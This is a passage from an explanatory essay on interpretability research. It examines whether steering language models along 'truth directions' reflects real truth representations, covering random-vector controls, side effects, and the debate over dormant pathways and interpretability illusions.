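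The comparison depends on memorized facts, and the model memorized those before the linear truth signal appeared. In the main experiment with trained embeddings, it memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, while the signal appeared only after around 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order in small transformers with two, five and nine layers, trained on simple English sentences.

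In this small world, a statement counts as true if it matches the most frequent pairing in training, so a misconception repeated often enough in the training text would also count as true. The mechanism therefore explains how a model could develop a direction that separates true from false statements, but the direction would represent agreement with the training data, which is close to common belief.

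Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the idea in Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting false rather than true sentences before the test sentence made the correct language about 4.6 times less probable. They then added three times the difference of means to all activations at layer 11, which tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

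This outcome doesn't involve the words TRUE and FALSE, so a vector that only promotes an answer word wouldn't explain it. A vector that makes the model more confident in whatever it has memorized might explain it, and the domain-specific directions in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* seem to have worked that way. But more confidence alone wouldn't turn a FALSE verdict into TRUE. Those flips would also require the later layers to use the truth signal when the model is prompted for a verdict, and the small model was never prompted for one.

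### Random vectors and side effects

The simplest alternative explanation is that any large change to the model's activations disrupts it enough to change its answers. Adding a random vector of the same length as the truth vector would test this. In LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 with any given direction, so it would change the activations by the same amount while barely moving them along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark report no such test.

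*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows why random vectors are a useful control. It compares vectors that switch a model's output between Chinese and English with random vectors of equal length. The language vectors worked better in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, but random vectors still shifted some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. A model could similarly drift towards TRUE or FALSE when disturbed, so a random vector might appear to flip judgments in one direction. An experimenter should therefore test random vectors on both true and false statements and compare the truth direction's effects with theirs, instead of assuming that random vectors have no effect.

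Random answers are a useful control too. The measure that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use, described earlier, subtracts a push's effect on a random ending of a statement from its effect on the correct ending. If a push raises the correct ending by 0.5 and the random one by 0.3 (invented numbers), the specific effect is 0.2. This corrects for pushes that make all uncommon words more probable. But it doesn't correct for a vector that makes any plausible ending more probable, because a random ending is usually implausible.

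Adding a vector can also affect text unrelated to the verdict. Adarsh and colleagues looked for the opposite label in the model's generated text, so they know that the steered models could still answer in the expected form. This doesn't show whether the vector changes other judgments. One could test that by asking the model whether a statement is about a city or is written in English. If adding the vector also turned correct "No" answers to those questions into "Yes", it would represent agreement in general rather than truth specifically. Yu and colleagues' checks on unrelated text wouldn't detect this.

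### Dormant pathways

The dormant pathways mentioned earlier normally play no role in a model's answer, but an intervention can activate them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, demonstrates this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is always x, and it comes only from the third number. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though other values could affect the output.

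If we run the network on the input 1 and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the value from a run on the input 5, the three numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for the input 5, although the patch leaves unchanged the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. The patch uses the variation in the first number to activate the second.

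Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name one person twice and another once, and the correct answer was the name that appears once. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone milk, the answer is Mary. The researchers optimized directions to make the model choose the other name, then removed the part of each direction that later computation ignores. If a direction works through a dormant pathway, removing that part should eliminate most of its effect.

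| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP worked better than patching the MLP's whole activation, but removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal. This is reassuring for truth directions, which experimenters usually add to the residual stream.

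Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can also reject good directions. In the tiny network, the obviously correct direction changes only the third number. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

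That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the test after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, while the correct one keeps 20%. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the correct direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates can make the directions swap roles.

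The disagreement over GPT-2 is mostly about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that the model solves 91.6% of the original task. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the model's preference matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components usually contribute to the answer. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because they think a pathway that an intervention can activate is a fact about the network, and interpretability methods should be able to discover it.

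Even if such pathways are common, they are less of a concern for difference-of-means directions than for optimized ones. A dormant feature has nearly the same value for true and false statements, so it almost disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. But Marks and Tegmark added their direction repeatedly in LLaMA-2-13B, which could push the activations beyond their usual range, where later layers may respond in ways they normally don't.
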